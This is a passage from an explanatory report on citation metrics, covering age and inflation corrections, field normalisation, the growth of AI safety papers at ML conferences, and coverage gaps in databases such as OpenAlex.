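Some institutions have used citations mechanically, though few people in this debate defend the practice. Italy's national assessment once automatically classified articles as high quality if they had enough citations and appeared in a sufficiently cited journal. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (2013) opposes relying on journal impact factors, which describe the journal and not the paper. By July 2015, more than 570 organisations and 12,300 individuals had signed it, including only three British universities. The Leiden Manifesto (2015), by Diana Hicks and four colleagues, warns more broadly against relying too heavily on metrics.

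Neither objection rules out counting a paper's citations. Wilsdon's group recommended that universities consider signing the San Francisco declaration, but it accepted that hiring panels could use article-level citations as a sign of academic impact if they allowed for the field's usual practices. It advised panels not to use journal impact factors at all.

The main reply is that peer review has serious faults too. The NeurIPS experiments show how noisy it is. Thelwall and colleagues list possible biases in the REF panels, including prejudice against rival methods and bias by institution or gender, and estimate that each assessor had to score about 370 outputs in roughly a year. The 2014 exercise cost an estimated £246 million, but panel members' time accounted for only £19 million of this, while universities spent £212 million preparing their submissions. Replacing the panels with citation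 counts would save little unless universities also stopped choosing which papers to submit.

Traag and Waltman, whose results are the most favourable to metrics, do not recommend replacing panels with metrics. (Waltman also co-wrote the Leiden Manifesto.) They accept that low agreement with peer review is a bad argument against metrics in fields like physics, but they share the worry that researchers would seek citations for their own sake. Past correlations can't rule this out, because they come from a system in which panels made the decisions.

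### Papers, authors and large groups

A citation count is a poor substitute for reading an individual paper. Even in chemistry, where agreement is best, ρ = 0.57 means that ranking papers by citations would reverse the experts' order for roughly three pairs in ten. The evidence that citations agree with expert judgement is weaker in machine learning, especially among papers accepted at a leading conference.

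None of these studies tests citations as a measure of individual authors. Averaging over an author's papers should remove some of the noise, but the errors are unlikely to cancel out because the papers often share a topic, collaborators and a reputation. Junior researchers also have few papers to average. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging them by their number of papers at top conferences for much the same reason, and a short citation record is at least as unreliable.

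Citations agree best with expert judgement for large groups working in the same field, provided one compares averages or shares rather than totals. In computer science, the agreement is only moderate even for large groups, with a correlation of 0.49 across departments that submitted 86 papers on average. A larger group reduces random error but not a bias that affects every paper in the group, such as the popularity of their topic.

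## Citations per year and the effect of a paper's age

A paper's age also biases citation counts. A paper from 2018 has had longer to collect citations than one from 2024, so a group with older papers tends to have higher counts even if its research is no better. The usual correction is to divide a paper's citations, C, by the number of years since it appeared, t, which gives C/t citations per year.

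A paper with 120 citations after four years scores 30, and so does a paper with 60 citations after two. Treating the two as equal assumes that the younger paper will keep up its pace and also reach 120 after four years. But few papers collect citations at a constant rate. Take two invented papers, A and B:

| Year after publication | New citations to A | New citations to B | A's citations per year so far | B's citations per year so far |
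| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 37 | 57 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 43 | 48 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 | 46 | 39 |

After two years B leads by 55 citations per year to 25, but after five years A leads by 46 to 39. Analysts usually compare papers of different ages on the same day. If A is five years old on that day and B is two, B leads by 55 to 46, although A will be ahead once B is five as well.

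### How citations rise and decline

Most papers get few citations at first, because other researchers need time to read them and publish their own work. The yearly number then rises to a peak and declines. According to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), well-cited papers commonly receive most of their citations within three to five years.

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modelled this curve using the citation histories of physics papers. They assume that a paper's chance of gaining another citation is proportional to the citations it already has, multiplied by its fitness (the research community's response to the work) and by an ageing factor that eventually fades. The total number of citations at time t is then

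c(t) = m(exp[λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)] − 1)

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages, and m is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set to 30. The other three parameters differ from paper to paper. Relative fitness, λ, measures the paper's appeal compared with other papers. Immediacy, μ, determines how soon its citations peak, and longevity, σ, determines how slowly they decay. The paper's total citations approach m(e^λ − 1), which depends only on λ because m is fixed. Two papers can therefore reach the same total with very different citations per year.

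For one physics paper, Wang and colleagues estimated λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2, with time in days. These values imply a lifetime total of about 500 citations. On this curve, the paper receives 11 citations per year after one year, 23 after ten years and 14 after thirty.

Differences in timing can also mislead people about whole journals. The impact factor of the biology journal *Cell* fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 a decade later. Yet Wang and colleagues estimate that the lifetime citation total for its papers rose from 366 for those published in 1996 to 573 for those published in 2005. The impact factor fell because it counts only early citations, and the papers had become slower to collect them.

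The model predicts citation counts fairly well for most papers. Given the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s, it produced a range that contained the true count 25 years later for 93.5% of the papers. However, *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) calls such forecasts highly inaccurate for the papers that end up most cited, because those papers do not stand out in their first five years. Both results can be right, since top papers are too rare to change the overall success rate much. Wang and colleagues also found that early and long-term citations stop correlating among the papers with the most long-term citations.

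Some papers, which bibliometricians call Sleeping Beauties, go almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract many citations. Any comparison based on a paper's first few years will miss them. Citations to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random graphs took off four decades after publication, when network science emerged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't account for such delayed rises. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) found that the most extreme cases tend to become important in disciplines other than the one in which they appeared. Sleeping Beauties are rare, and *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that the chance of a paper awakening from a deep sleep falls rapidly the longer it has slept.

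Citations to AI papers seem to rise and fall quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that citations to AI-related papers accelerate faster than citations to other papers, and slow down faster after their peak. In computer vision, the average time for the most-cited fifth of papers to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). Part of that fall may be an artefact, because recent papers that gain citations slowly have not reached 100 yet and may be missing from the average. If AI papers do peak sooner, their citation rate in the first two years is an especially poor guide to their rate in the next three.

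### Three remedies

A fixed citation window counts only the citations each paper receives in a set period after publication, such as its first five years. This avoids assuming a constant citation rate, but the length of the window can change which paper ranks higher. B has 110 citations to A's 50 after two years, but 195 to A's 230 after five. A long window also excludes recent work. In December 2026, a five-year window excludes every paper published after December 2021, including all research on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A short window includes newer papers but favours those whose citations peak early.

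Another remedy is to compare each paper only with others from the same publication year. For example, *From Node2Vec to GPT-based GraphRAG* (Vital, Silva and Amancio, 2026) checks whether a paper is in the top 10% of its journal at the same number of years after publication. This also deals with most changes in citing habits, because all the papers in a group have had the same years in which to be cited. However, a rank shows only how a paper did against its contemporaries, not whether they were a strong group. *Methods to account for citation inflation in research evaluation* (Petersen, Pan and colleagues, 2019) also points out that adding up percentiles doesn't give a meaningful total for a researcher or institution. In the most recent year, when most papers have hardly any citations, one or two more can move a paper a long way up the ranking.

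These two remedies work well together. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (She, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) counted each paper's citations over ten years and divided the count by the average for papers published in the same year.

A log transform replaces a count C with ln(1 + C), adding 1 so that papers with no citations can be included. It makes the step from 10 citations to 100 about as large as the step from 100 to 1,000, so a single famous paper no longer dominates an average. For the invented research group whose tenth paper raised its mean to 100 citations, averaging the logs and converting back gives about 7, much closer to the group's typical paper. The transform doesn't correct for age, so it has to be combined with one of the other remedies. It also reduces the weight of the most-cited papers, which is a drawback when measuring a group's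 total influence.

*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) combines a fixed window with a log transform. Li and Jacobson trained a neural network on arXiv papers to predict ln(1 + C), where C is the citation count, for each of the first five years from the title, abstract and publication date. They left a paper out of the data for any window it had not yet completed. The network ranked papers more accurately by five-year citations than by one-year citations, which Li and Jacobson attribute to noise in the early counts.

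They decided against adjusting for publication year because they thought that the fixed window already made most of the adjustment and that averages for recent years were noisy. Instead, they gave the network each paper's publication date so it could learn how citation patterns change over time. This is reasonable for a prediction model, but comparing the raw five-year counts of a 2015 paper and a 2021 paper doesn't account for those changes.

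### When a paper's clock starts

Every measure that adjusts for a paper's age needs a starting date, but many datasets record only the year of publication. Suppose two papers each receive five citations a month from the day they appear, one on 1 January 2024 and the other on 1 December 2024. By the end of 2025 they have 120 and 65 citations. An analyst who counts 2024 and 2025 as two whole years will credit them with 60 and 32.5 citations a year, although both are cited at the same rate.

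Windows made of calendar years have the same problem. Cottier and colleagues' comparison of companies counts citations from the year of publication and the three years after it, so the January paper gets 48 months and the December paper gets 37. Using exact dates solves this but makes the rates of very new papers erratic. For example, three citations in a paper's first two weeks works out to 78 a year.

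Preprints raise a harder problem, because researchers can read and cite a paper long before its formal publication. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, was available by 2017, but a database of AI safety research dated it 2020, the year it was formally published. Suppose a paper with this history had 30 citations at the end of 2022. Its rate would be 15 a year counting from the end of 2020, but 6 a year counting from the end of 2017. A fixed window that opened in 2020 would miss the first three years of citations.

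The database dated preprints by their first appearance and published articles by their publication, so a preprint's date changes when a journal or conference publishes it. This moves papers from earlier years into later ones and can make the latest year look more productive than it was. Dating every paper by its first public appearance would be more consistent, but it would require finding the original date of each published paper.

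Dividing by age can also understate an old paper's citations per year. The earliest date in Li and Jacobson's data is 1825, because people have uploaded some historical papers to arXiv, which opened in 1991. Dividing by that paper's age would spread its citations from other arXiv papers over about 200 years, although arXiv has existed for only 35 of them.

### Citation inflation

Even for papers of the same age, a citation from 2026 counts for less than one from 2006, because more papers appear each year and their reference lists are longer, which increases the total number of citations. Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The Memory of Science*, measured this growth in 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012. In the natural sciences, the number of papers grew by about 3.3% a year and the number of references per paper by 1.8%. They found that the total number of references grew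 by 5.6% a year, doubling roughly every 12 years. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) gives a later estimate of 5.1%, or a doubling every 13.6 years.

The same citation count means less than it used to because the total number of references has grown. About 30% of science papers from 1980 had no citations after five years, compared with about 10% of those from 2005. Petersen and colleagues found that a paper from 1965 needed just under 100 citations within ten years to be in the top 1%, while a paper from 2000 needed 200. Counting citations over a fixed number of years after publication therefore doesn't remove the effect. Growth can also make an old paper look like a Sleeping Beauty, a paper that is recognized long after publication, because it may get more citations per year now than in its first decade even if its share of all references hasn't risen.

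*Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (2024) objects to how long reference lists have become in papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. It argues that some authors pad their lists to make their papers look more valuable, and that each citation therefore carries less weight now.

arXiv, where much AI research first appears, has recently grown far faster than these long-run averages. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. Boboris says that AI tools are contributing to the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. arXiv tightened its limit on how many papers each person can submit on 1 October, but *Submissions to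 preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a new record of 42,152 submissions for that month.

Petersen and colleagues propose correcting citations the way economists correct prices for inflation. Each new paper can cite an older one only once, so the number of papers published in a year, n(t), is the most citations any paper could receive that year. To express every citation in 2010 terms, they multiply the citations from year t by n(2010)/n(t), using publication numbers for the relevant research area. In their example, two papers published in the same journal in 1974 each receive 20 citations, one a year, the first in its first 20 years and the second between 1994 and 2013. After the correction, the first has 78 citations and the second has 39.

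The correction makes a large difference to long careers. Pan and colleagues applied it to 551 biologists and physicists and found that it raised their citation totals by 31% on average, with the largest increases for researchers who had started earliest. Over five years, the correction usually matters much less. If the number of papers grows by 4% a year, A still has more corrected citations than B, 244 to 216 in fifth-year terms. But if it grows by 40% a year, B has more, 485 to 410, because more of its citations came early, when there were fewer papers to cite it. Nobody knows whether arXiv's current pace will last that long, and submissions are only a rough guide to how many papers could cite a given one. Safety research has also grown faster than AI research as a whole, so the two may need different corrections.

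It isn't settled how strong the correction should be. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue that adjusting for the growth in publications gives early citations too much weight, and propose adjusting for the growth in references instead. There is also a case for leaving the count uncorrected, because a corrected count is closer to a paper's share of the available attention than to the number of later papers it affected. A paper that changes the work of 200 researchers in a large field has influenced more people than one that changes the work of 100 in a small field.

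### When citations per year is usable

Ranking papers of the same age by citations per year gives the same order as ranking them by total citations. When ages differ, dividing by age can change the order, but the result depends on the assumption that papers gain citations at a constant rate. The measure therefore works best for correcting small differences in age among papers from the same field that are past their early rise in citations and have reliable dates of first appearance. Papers less than about two years old are better compared with others that appeared in the same few months.

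Citations per year can also be used to roughly compare papers published a few years apart if their rates differ greatly. On the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to their physics paper, citations per year double between the first year and the fifth, but rise only from 19 to 23 between the third year and the sixth. For papers with a similar history, age alone could explain a 20% lead for a six-year-old paper over a three-year-old one, but not a tenfold lead.

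## Comparing papers across fields

Papers of the same age can have very different citation counts because they belong to different fields. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (Ludo Waltman, 2015) gives the example of a biochemistry paper with 25 citations and a mathematics paper with 10. The mathematics paper has done better for its field, because biochemistry papers average roughly ten times as many citations as mathematics papers. Field normalisation corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for a reference set, usually all papers from the same field and year, or by ranking the paper within that set. This is fairly straightforward for biochemistry and mathematics but harder for AI safety, which is a small, fast-growing part of the field that people want to compare it with.

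### Why citation rates differ between fields

A field's mean citation count is the number of times its papers appear in reference lists, in any field, divided by the number of papers in the field. Size alone doesn't change this mean, because a field with twice as many papers produces twice as many references, but those references are spread over twice as many papers.

Dorta-González and Dorta-González (2013), in *Comparing journals from different fields of Science and Social Science*, split this mean into five factors. Their version covers the citations that a field's papers from the previous two years receive in the current year:

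mean citations = a × r × p × w × b

- a is the number of papers the field publishes this year divided by the number it published in the previous two years, so it rises with growth.
- r is the average number of references per paper.
- p is the share of those references that go to journals in the database.
- w is the share of these that go to papers from the previous two years.
- b is the number of citations the field receives, from inside and outside, divided by the number it gives.

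The formula is exact, because everything cancels except the citations received and the number of papers that received them.

Althouse, West and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, measured the first four factors for journals in 2004. Two of their fields show how large the differences can be:

| | Molecular and cell biology | Computer science |
| --- | --- | --- |
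| Papers this year, divided by papers in the previous two years | 0.515 | 0.717 |
| References per paper | 45.8 | 17.2 |
| Share of references that go to the previous two years | 20.5% | 19.3% |
| Share of those that go to journals in the database | 80.3% | 26.6% |
| Mean citations to papers from the previous two years | 4.76 | 0.63 |

The biology papers had 7.5 times as many citations as the computer science papers, mostly because biologists wrote longer reference lists and the database covered more of what they cited. The four factors multiply to 3.9 for biology, which is below its actual citation rate and implies that the field received about 23% more citations than it made. For computer science they multiply to 0.63, which is close to the actual rate, so the field received about as many citations as it made.

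Across 88 fields, database coverage accounted for about half of the variation that the four factors explained. The length of reference lists accounted for 27%, the share of recent references for 20% and growth for 3%. Marx and Bornmann (2014) put even more weight on coverage in *On the causes of subject-specific citation rates in Web of Science*. They found that reference lists have similar lengths in most broad disciplines, but that in 2000 Web of Science could link 1.66 references per paper to its own records in the humanities, compared with 16.87 in the natural sciences. List lengths vary more between narrow fields, where Dorta-González and Dorta-González report averages from 14 references in marine engineering to 76 in cell and tissue engineering.

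The figure for computer science is therefore low partly because the database covered journals, while computer scientists publish more at conferences. Their citing habits have also changed since 2004, at least in AI. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987, 61 in 2022 and 55 in 2024. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) reports that the mean age of the works that AI papers cite fell by 43% between 2013 and 2022, compared with 4% in the rest of computer science. Longer reference lists and newer references both raise the early citation counts of AI papers. The mean age probably fell partly because the field is growing fast, so most of the work available to cite is recent.

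Growth mattered little in 2004 because few fields were growing quickly. If a field grows at a steady rate g, then a = (1 + g)²/(2 + g). This gives 0.50 for a field that isn't growing, 0.58 at 10% a year and 1.33 for a field that doubles every year. Of the 50 largest fields that Althouse and colleagues list, 49 had values below 0.59. The exception was computer science, whose value of 0.717 corresponds to steady growth of about 28% a year. If citing habits are the same, recent papers in a field that doubles every year get 2.7 times as many citations as those in a static field. Althouse and colleagues point out that steady growth keeps the mean at a higher level but doesn't make it keep rising.

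### Scores based on a reference set

The most common method divides a paper's citations, c, by the expected number, e, which is the mean for all papers from the same field and year. Analysts often also match the type of document, since review articles attract more citations than ordinary papers. A group's mean normalised citation score is the average of these ratios over its n papers:

MNCS = (1/n) Σ cᵢ/eᵢ

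A score of 1 is average for the field. Scopus calls the same measure field-weighted citation impact. OpenAlex's version compares a work with others of the same type and year in the same "primary field", according to *Quantifying the impact of clinical-academic collaborations* (2026). OpenAlex has only 26 of these fields, according to *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026). An AI safety paper's OpenAlex score will therefore usually compare it with computer science as a whole.

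A group's score can be either the average of its papers' ratios of actual to expected citations or its total citations divided by the total expected. In an example from Waltman's review, a group has five papers with 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations, and the expected numbers are 21, 4, 2, 5 and 2. The ratios average 1.07, which puts the group slightly above average, but dividing the total of 30 citations by the expected 34 gives 0.88. The results differ because averaging the ratios gives more weight to citations in fields where citations are scarce. With that method, one more citation to the last paper would add 0.1 to the group's score, while one more to the first would add less than 0.01. Most researchers now prefer to average the ratios, though Henk Moed has argued that a citation should count the same whichever of a group's papers receives it. For countries and whole institutions, the two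 methods give similar results.

Dividing by the mean leaves the skew in place, so one famous paper can still dominate a group's score. The normalised log-transformed citation score reduces this by taking logs first:

NLCS = ln(1 + c) / (mean of ln(1 + c) in the reference set)

*A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (Nunkoo and Thelwall, 2025) used this score for 1,566 articles from Mauritius because a few highly cited articles could otherwise have had a large influence on the results.

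A paper's percentile rank is the percentage of papers in the reference set that have no more citations than it does. It ignores the size of the gaps between papers' citation counts. A related measure for groups is the top-10% share, the percentage of a group's papers that are among the 10% most cited in their fields and years. Both of the main citation-based university rankings use the top-10% share.

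Suppose a reference set has ten papers, with 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 13, 20, 35 and 110 citations. The mean is 20. Four of the papers would score as follows:

| Citations | Divided by the mean | Log score | Percentile rank | In the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 100 | Yes |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 80 | No |
| 9 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 60 | No |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 20 | No |

The paper with 9 citations is well below average on the first score and slightly above average on the log score. If the top paper had 1,110 citations instead of 110, the first score for the paper with 9 would fall from 0.45 to 0.075, but its log score would fall only from 1.06 to 0.96, and its percentile rank would stay at 60.

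Tied citation counts complicate percentiles. If 8 papers out of 100 have more than five citations and another 5 have exactly five, no threshold picks out exactly 10%. An analyst has to accept 8% or 13%, or count each of the five tied papers as two fifths of a top-10% paper. Ties are most common among recent papers, since most of them have only a few citations.

The same normalised score can also mean different things in different fields. Radicchi and colleagues fitted the lognormal curve to citations divided by the field average and claimed that the curve is the same in every field. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (2011) tested this with ten years of citations in 221 fields. Waltman, reviewing this and similar work, concludes that the claim was too strong. A score of 2 therefore gives a paper roughly, but not exactly, the same rank in most fields.

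### The dispute over averaging logs and percentiles

To compare laboratories, an analyst has to combine the scores of many papers. In *The misuse of the nonlinear field normalization method* (2023), Xing Wang argues that log scores and percentile ranks can't legitimately be added or averaged because they are nonlinear. Ten extra citations raise a rarely cited paper's score a lot but a highly cited paper's score hardly at all. Robin Haunschild and Lutz Bornmann objected in 2024 that Wang had not checked the results against an outside standard such as peer review. Wang replied that a mathematical argument doesn't need such a check.

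Tang (2025, *How large is the error effect*) measured how much university rankings depend on whether citation counts are divided by the mean or converted to percentile ranks and averaged, using articles from 2014 and the 1,000 universities that published the most. Within a single field, averaging percentile ranks can change a university's rank, but dividing by the mean can't, because it divides every count by the same number. In physics, Stanford was 49th by average citations and 202nd by average percentile, and Lomonosov Moscow State University went from 513th to 672nd. When Tang added up scores instead of averaging them, Huazhong University of Science and Technology went from 150th to 35th, since a percentile total rewards publishing many papers. Across all fields together, the two kinds of average had a correlation of more than 0.9.

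Tang calls these differences errors, which assumes that the average based on raw citations is correct, but the two ranks measure different things. Stanford's physics papers averaged 73 citations, three times the average for the field, and their average percentile was 71. A few extremely successful papers can greatly raise the average citation count, but they have less effect on the average percentile because no paper can score above 100.

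The mathematical objection also depends on the assumption that each citation adds an equal amount of whatever the analyst wants to measure. That is reasonable for total influence, but not for quality. In the British research assessments, expert scores rose roughly with the logarithm of citations, so log scores measure quality in more even steps than raw counts do.

Mixing document types caused more distortion than any of this. For the 100 universities with the most publications between 2014 and 2020, Tang found a correlation of 0.94 between the mean normalised score and the average percentile when including only articles, but 0.22 when including every type of document. AI companies publish conference papers, preprints, technical reports and blog posts, so any comparison between the companies should state which it includes.

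### Methods that need no list of fields

All the methods so far require someone to sort papers into fields. Citing-side normalisation avoids this by weighting each citation according to the paper that gives it. If a citing paper has r references, each of its citations counts as 1/r, and a paper's score is the sum of these weights:

S = Σ 1/rⱼ

A mathematics paper cited by 10 papers with 20 references each scores 0.5, as does a biomedical paper cited by 25 papers with 50 references each.

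This method suits a paper that several fields cite, because no single reference set would fit it. *Methods for the generation of normalized citation impact scores in bibliometrics* (2014) uses the example of Hirsch's paper on the h-index, which 1,589 papers in the data had cited. The journals of those citing papers carried 2,778 subject labels, including 698 for computer science, 61 for environmental science and 18 for materials science.

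Citing-side normalisation corrects for long reference lists but not for a field's growth. The references in each citing paper share a total weight of 1, however many there are. If a field's papers cite only one another, their average score is therefore the number of citing papers divided by the number of papers they can cite, and this ratio is higher when the field is growing.

Researchers also disagree about whether the method works better than dividing by a field average. Two studies cited in Waltman's review favour the field average. Daniel Sirtes criticised this kind of test because it uses the same list of fields as the field average, which gives the field average an advantage. Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck found in their own tests that the method worked better, but Javier Ruiz-Castillo then challenged their findings.

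The relative citation ratio, which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced in 2016, builds a separate reference set for every paper. It uses co-citation, meaning that two papers appear together in a later paper's reference list. The papers that others cite alongside a given paper serve as its field. The ratio is

RCR = A / (k₀ + k₁F)

where A is the paper's citations per year and F is the average citation rate of the journals that published the co-cited papers. The constants k₀ and k₁ come from a regression on NIH-funded papers from the same year, so a score of 1 is typical of those papers. The creators called the ratio "well correlated" with expert judgement. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, cite a later study that found only a low to medium correlation, no better than for other normalised measures.

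The ratio is a poor fit for AI because its benchmark is biomedical and it depends on journal averages, which mean little for papers that appear at conferences or as preprints. Co-citation also makes the reference set depend on who cites the paper. If capability papers cite a safety paper alongside famous papers on language models, the ratio will compare the safety paper with those.

### How the reference set changes the answer

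Take an invented safety paper with 60 citations, and suppose that papers from the same year average 10 citations in computer science, 30 in machine learning and 80 in AI safety. If each group followed the lognormal curve that Radicchi and colleagues fitted, the paper would compare with them as follows:

| Reference set | Mean citations | Paper's score | Share of the set with fewer citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
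| Computer science | 10 | 6 | 98% |
| Machine learning | 30 | 2 | 88% |
| AI safety | 80 | 0.75 | 62% |

The paper's score of 6 is outstanding for computer science, and its score of 0.75 is below average for AI safety, although it still has more citations than most safety papers. Each score is correct for its reference set, so a company advertising the paper and a critic replying to the company could truthfully quote different scores.

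Waltman and van Eck argue that there is no objective way to choose which differences in citation rates to correct for. An analyst might correct for the fact that information science gets fewer citations than the life sciences. But within information science, papers on measuring research get more citations than papers on libraries, so the analyst could correct for that too, and then for differences between topics and between empirical and theoretical papers. Correcting for every difference would leave nothing to measure. Ronald Kostoff argued that a paper can only be meaningfully compared with a few very similar papers that an expert has picked by hand.

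The choice of fields also matters in practice, especially for small groups. Waltman and van Eck scored 130 research groups at one European university using the roughly 250 subject categories in Web of Science, and again using about 4,000 narrower fields. For about one group in seven, the top-10% share changed by more than five percentage points. All of these groups had at least 50 papers. Any one company probably has fewer than that among the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected.

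Broad fields cause a different problem, because a paper on a crowded topic gets compared with papers on less studied ones. *Metrics Over Merit* (2025), an opinion paper, argues that field-weighted scores favour popular topics over new ideas. This criticism is fair when the reference set is much broader than the topic. Li and Jacobson decided not to normalise by field because Semantic Scholar's fields are too coarse and its single labels often misdescribe papers that span several disciplines.

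Narrowing the reference set to safety papers would deal with that complaint, but it makes the main comparison impossible. If N safety papers have a mean of e citations, the average of their normalised scores is

(1/N) Σ cᵢ/e = e/e = 1

If analysts divide each safety paper's citations by the average for safety papers, the results average exactly 1, whatever that average is. The same is true of capability papers normalised against capability papers. Safety papers could have ten times as many citations as capability papers, or a tenth as many, and the two normalised averages would still be equal. Normalising within safety can show whether one laboratory's safety papers do better than the typical safety paper, but not whether safety papers get more citations than capability papers.

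To compare AI safety papers with capability papers, an analyst needs a common reference set, such as all machine-learning papers from the same year. This preserves the difference in citations between the two groups, including any part due to longer reference lists, better database coverage or faster growth. The analyst needs to estimate those effects separately, and growth may well be the largest for safety papers.

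### The growth of safety research

A 2026 classification provides yearly counts of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted 55,794 papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class centres on frontier AI systems and misalignment. Its largest topics are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457.

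| Year | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety papers as a share of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

Safety has no sharp boundary with the neighbouring classes, and a paper's title and abstract don't always show where it belongs. The papers not classed as safety include research on fairness and reliability, which some researchers would count as safety work, so they are not all capability papers. The counts also exclude preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

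There were 48 safety papers in 2022 and 2,214 from 2023 to 2026, or 46 later papers for each earlier one. There were 4,950 other papers in 2022 and 37,538 in the later period, or 7.6 for each. If every later paper cited exactly one 2022 paper from its own group, the 2022 safety papers would average 46 citations and the others 7.6. Safety's sixfold lead would come entirely from its faster growth in papers, because later papers in both groups would cite at the same rate.

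In reality, safety papers cite papers on new models and training methods, and other papers cite safety work. This can shrink the lead or remove it. The table below keeps the assumption of one citation per later paper but changes where the citations go:

| Safety papers' citations that go to safety | Other papers' citations that go to safety | Mean per 2022 safety paper | Mean per other 2022 paper |
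| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 46 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 0% | 23 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 1% | 31 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 0% | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| In proportion to the number of 2022 papers | In proportion to the number of 2022 papers | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the last row, authors cite papers without regard to which group the papers belong to, and growth gives safety no advantage. If other papers never cited safety work, at least 17% of safety papers' citations would have to go to earlier safety papers for the two averages to be equal. But there are so many other papers that if even 1% of their citations went to safety work, the average 2022 safety paper would gain nearly 8 citations. The average for safety therefore depends heavily on the small share of other papers' citations that go to safety work.

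The counts show that growth alone could give safety papers a large lead. Measuring how much of a lead it does produce would require the papers' reference lists. Even if growth explains the lead, the citations can still reflect influence. If 46 later papers build on one paper from 2022, that paper has influenced all of them, whether or not its author was lucky in choosing its topic. But a lead that came from growth would not show that the early safety papers were better than other papers, or that a safety paper written now will do as well.

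Newer safety papers have less to gain from the growth of safety research. In the two years after publication, the number of new safety papers per 2022 safety paper was 3.2 times the number of new non-safety papers per 2022 non-safety paper. This ratio was 3.6 for papers from 2023 but only 1.8 for those from 2024, which means safety research was still growing faster than the rest of the field, but by a smaller margin.

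One could try to remove the effect with Petersen and colleagues' inflation correction, which scales down citations from years with more papers. A citation from 2025 to a 2022 safety paper would count as 48/744, or 0.06, using the number of safety papers, and as 4,998/12,249, or 0.41, using all accepted papers. The first figure would be right if only safety papers cited safety papers, and the second if all papers cited them equally often. An analyst would have to sort the citing papers, as well as the cited ones, into safety and other work to find a figure in between.

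## What the databases count and what they miss

Normalisation can't restore citations that a database missed. In December 2025, OpenAlex showed fewer than 7,000 citations to the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, while Google Scholar showed more than 200,000. That case is extreme, but the share of missing citations differs from company to company, and much AI safety research appears in places that the databases hardly cover.

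### How an index builds a count

An index has to find papers, recognise different versions of the same paper, link each reference to the paper it cites, and identify the authors' institutions. Errors can occur at each step, and AI papers are harder to index correctly than most.

According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, the database collects records from repositories and from Crossref and DataCite, two agencies that register research documents. Registered documents have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that makes them easy to track. Many AI papers have no DOI, and arXiv began assigning DOIs only around 2022. Miura (2025) calculated that OpenAlex was missing about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers, mostly from 2007 to 2021, although it covered more than 98% of the papers on most other preprint servers.

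Recent papers are often missing too. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which assembled a large collection of AI papers, found that every index lags on new preprints. *MasterSet* (2026) compared Semantic Scholar with the official paper lists of four leading AI conferences and found discrepancies for every conference in every year. The worst gaps were for 2024 and 2025, because Semantic Scholar had not yet added many of the papers. Semantic Scholar also returned workshop papers as main conference papers, and it listed entire volumes of proceedings as single papers.

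According to its *Works Overview*, OpenAlex adds a new record to an existing work if the two match and otherwise creates a new work. If a preprint and its conference version don't match, perhaps because the authors changed the title, the paper gets two entries and its citations may be split between them. DOIs don't fully prevent duplicate entries. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) discarded 39,481 records because at least one of the three databases had several entries for the same DOI.

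Cottier and colleagues found that 14% of the works in their initial list of company papers had the same title as another entry. They kept the entry with the most citations and removed the others. Suppose a paper has 80 citations on its preprint entry and 50 on its conference entry. The true total is between 80 and 130, depending on how many of the 50 also appear among the 80. Keeping only the larger entry avoids double counting but may miss up to 50 citations.

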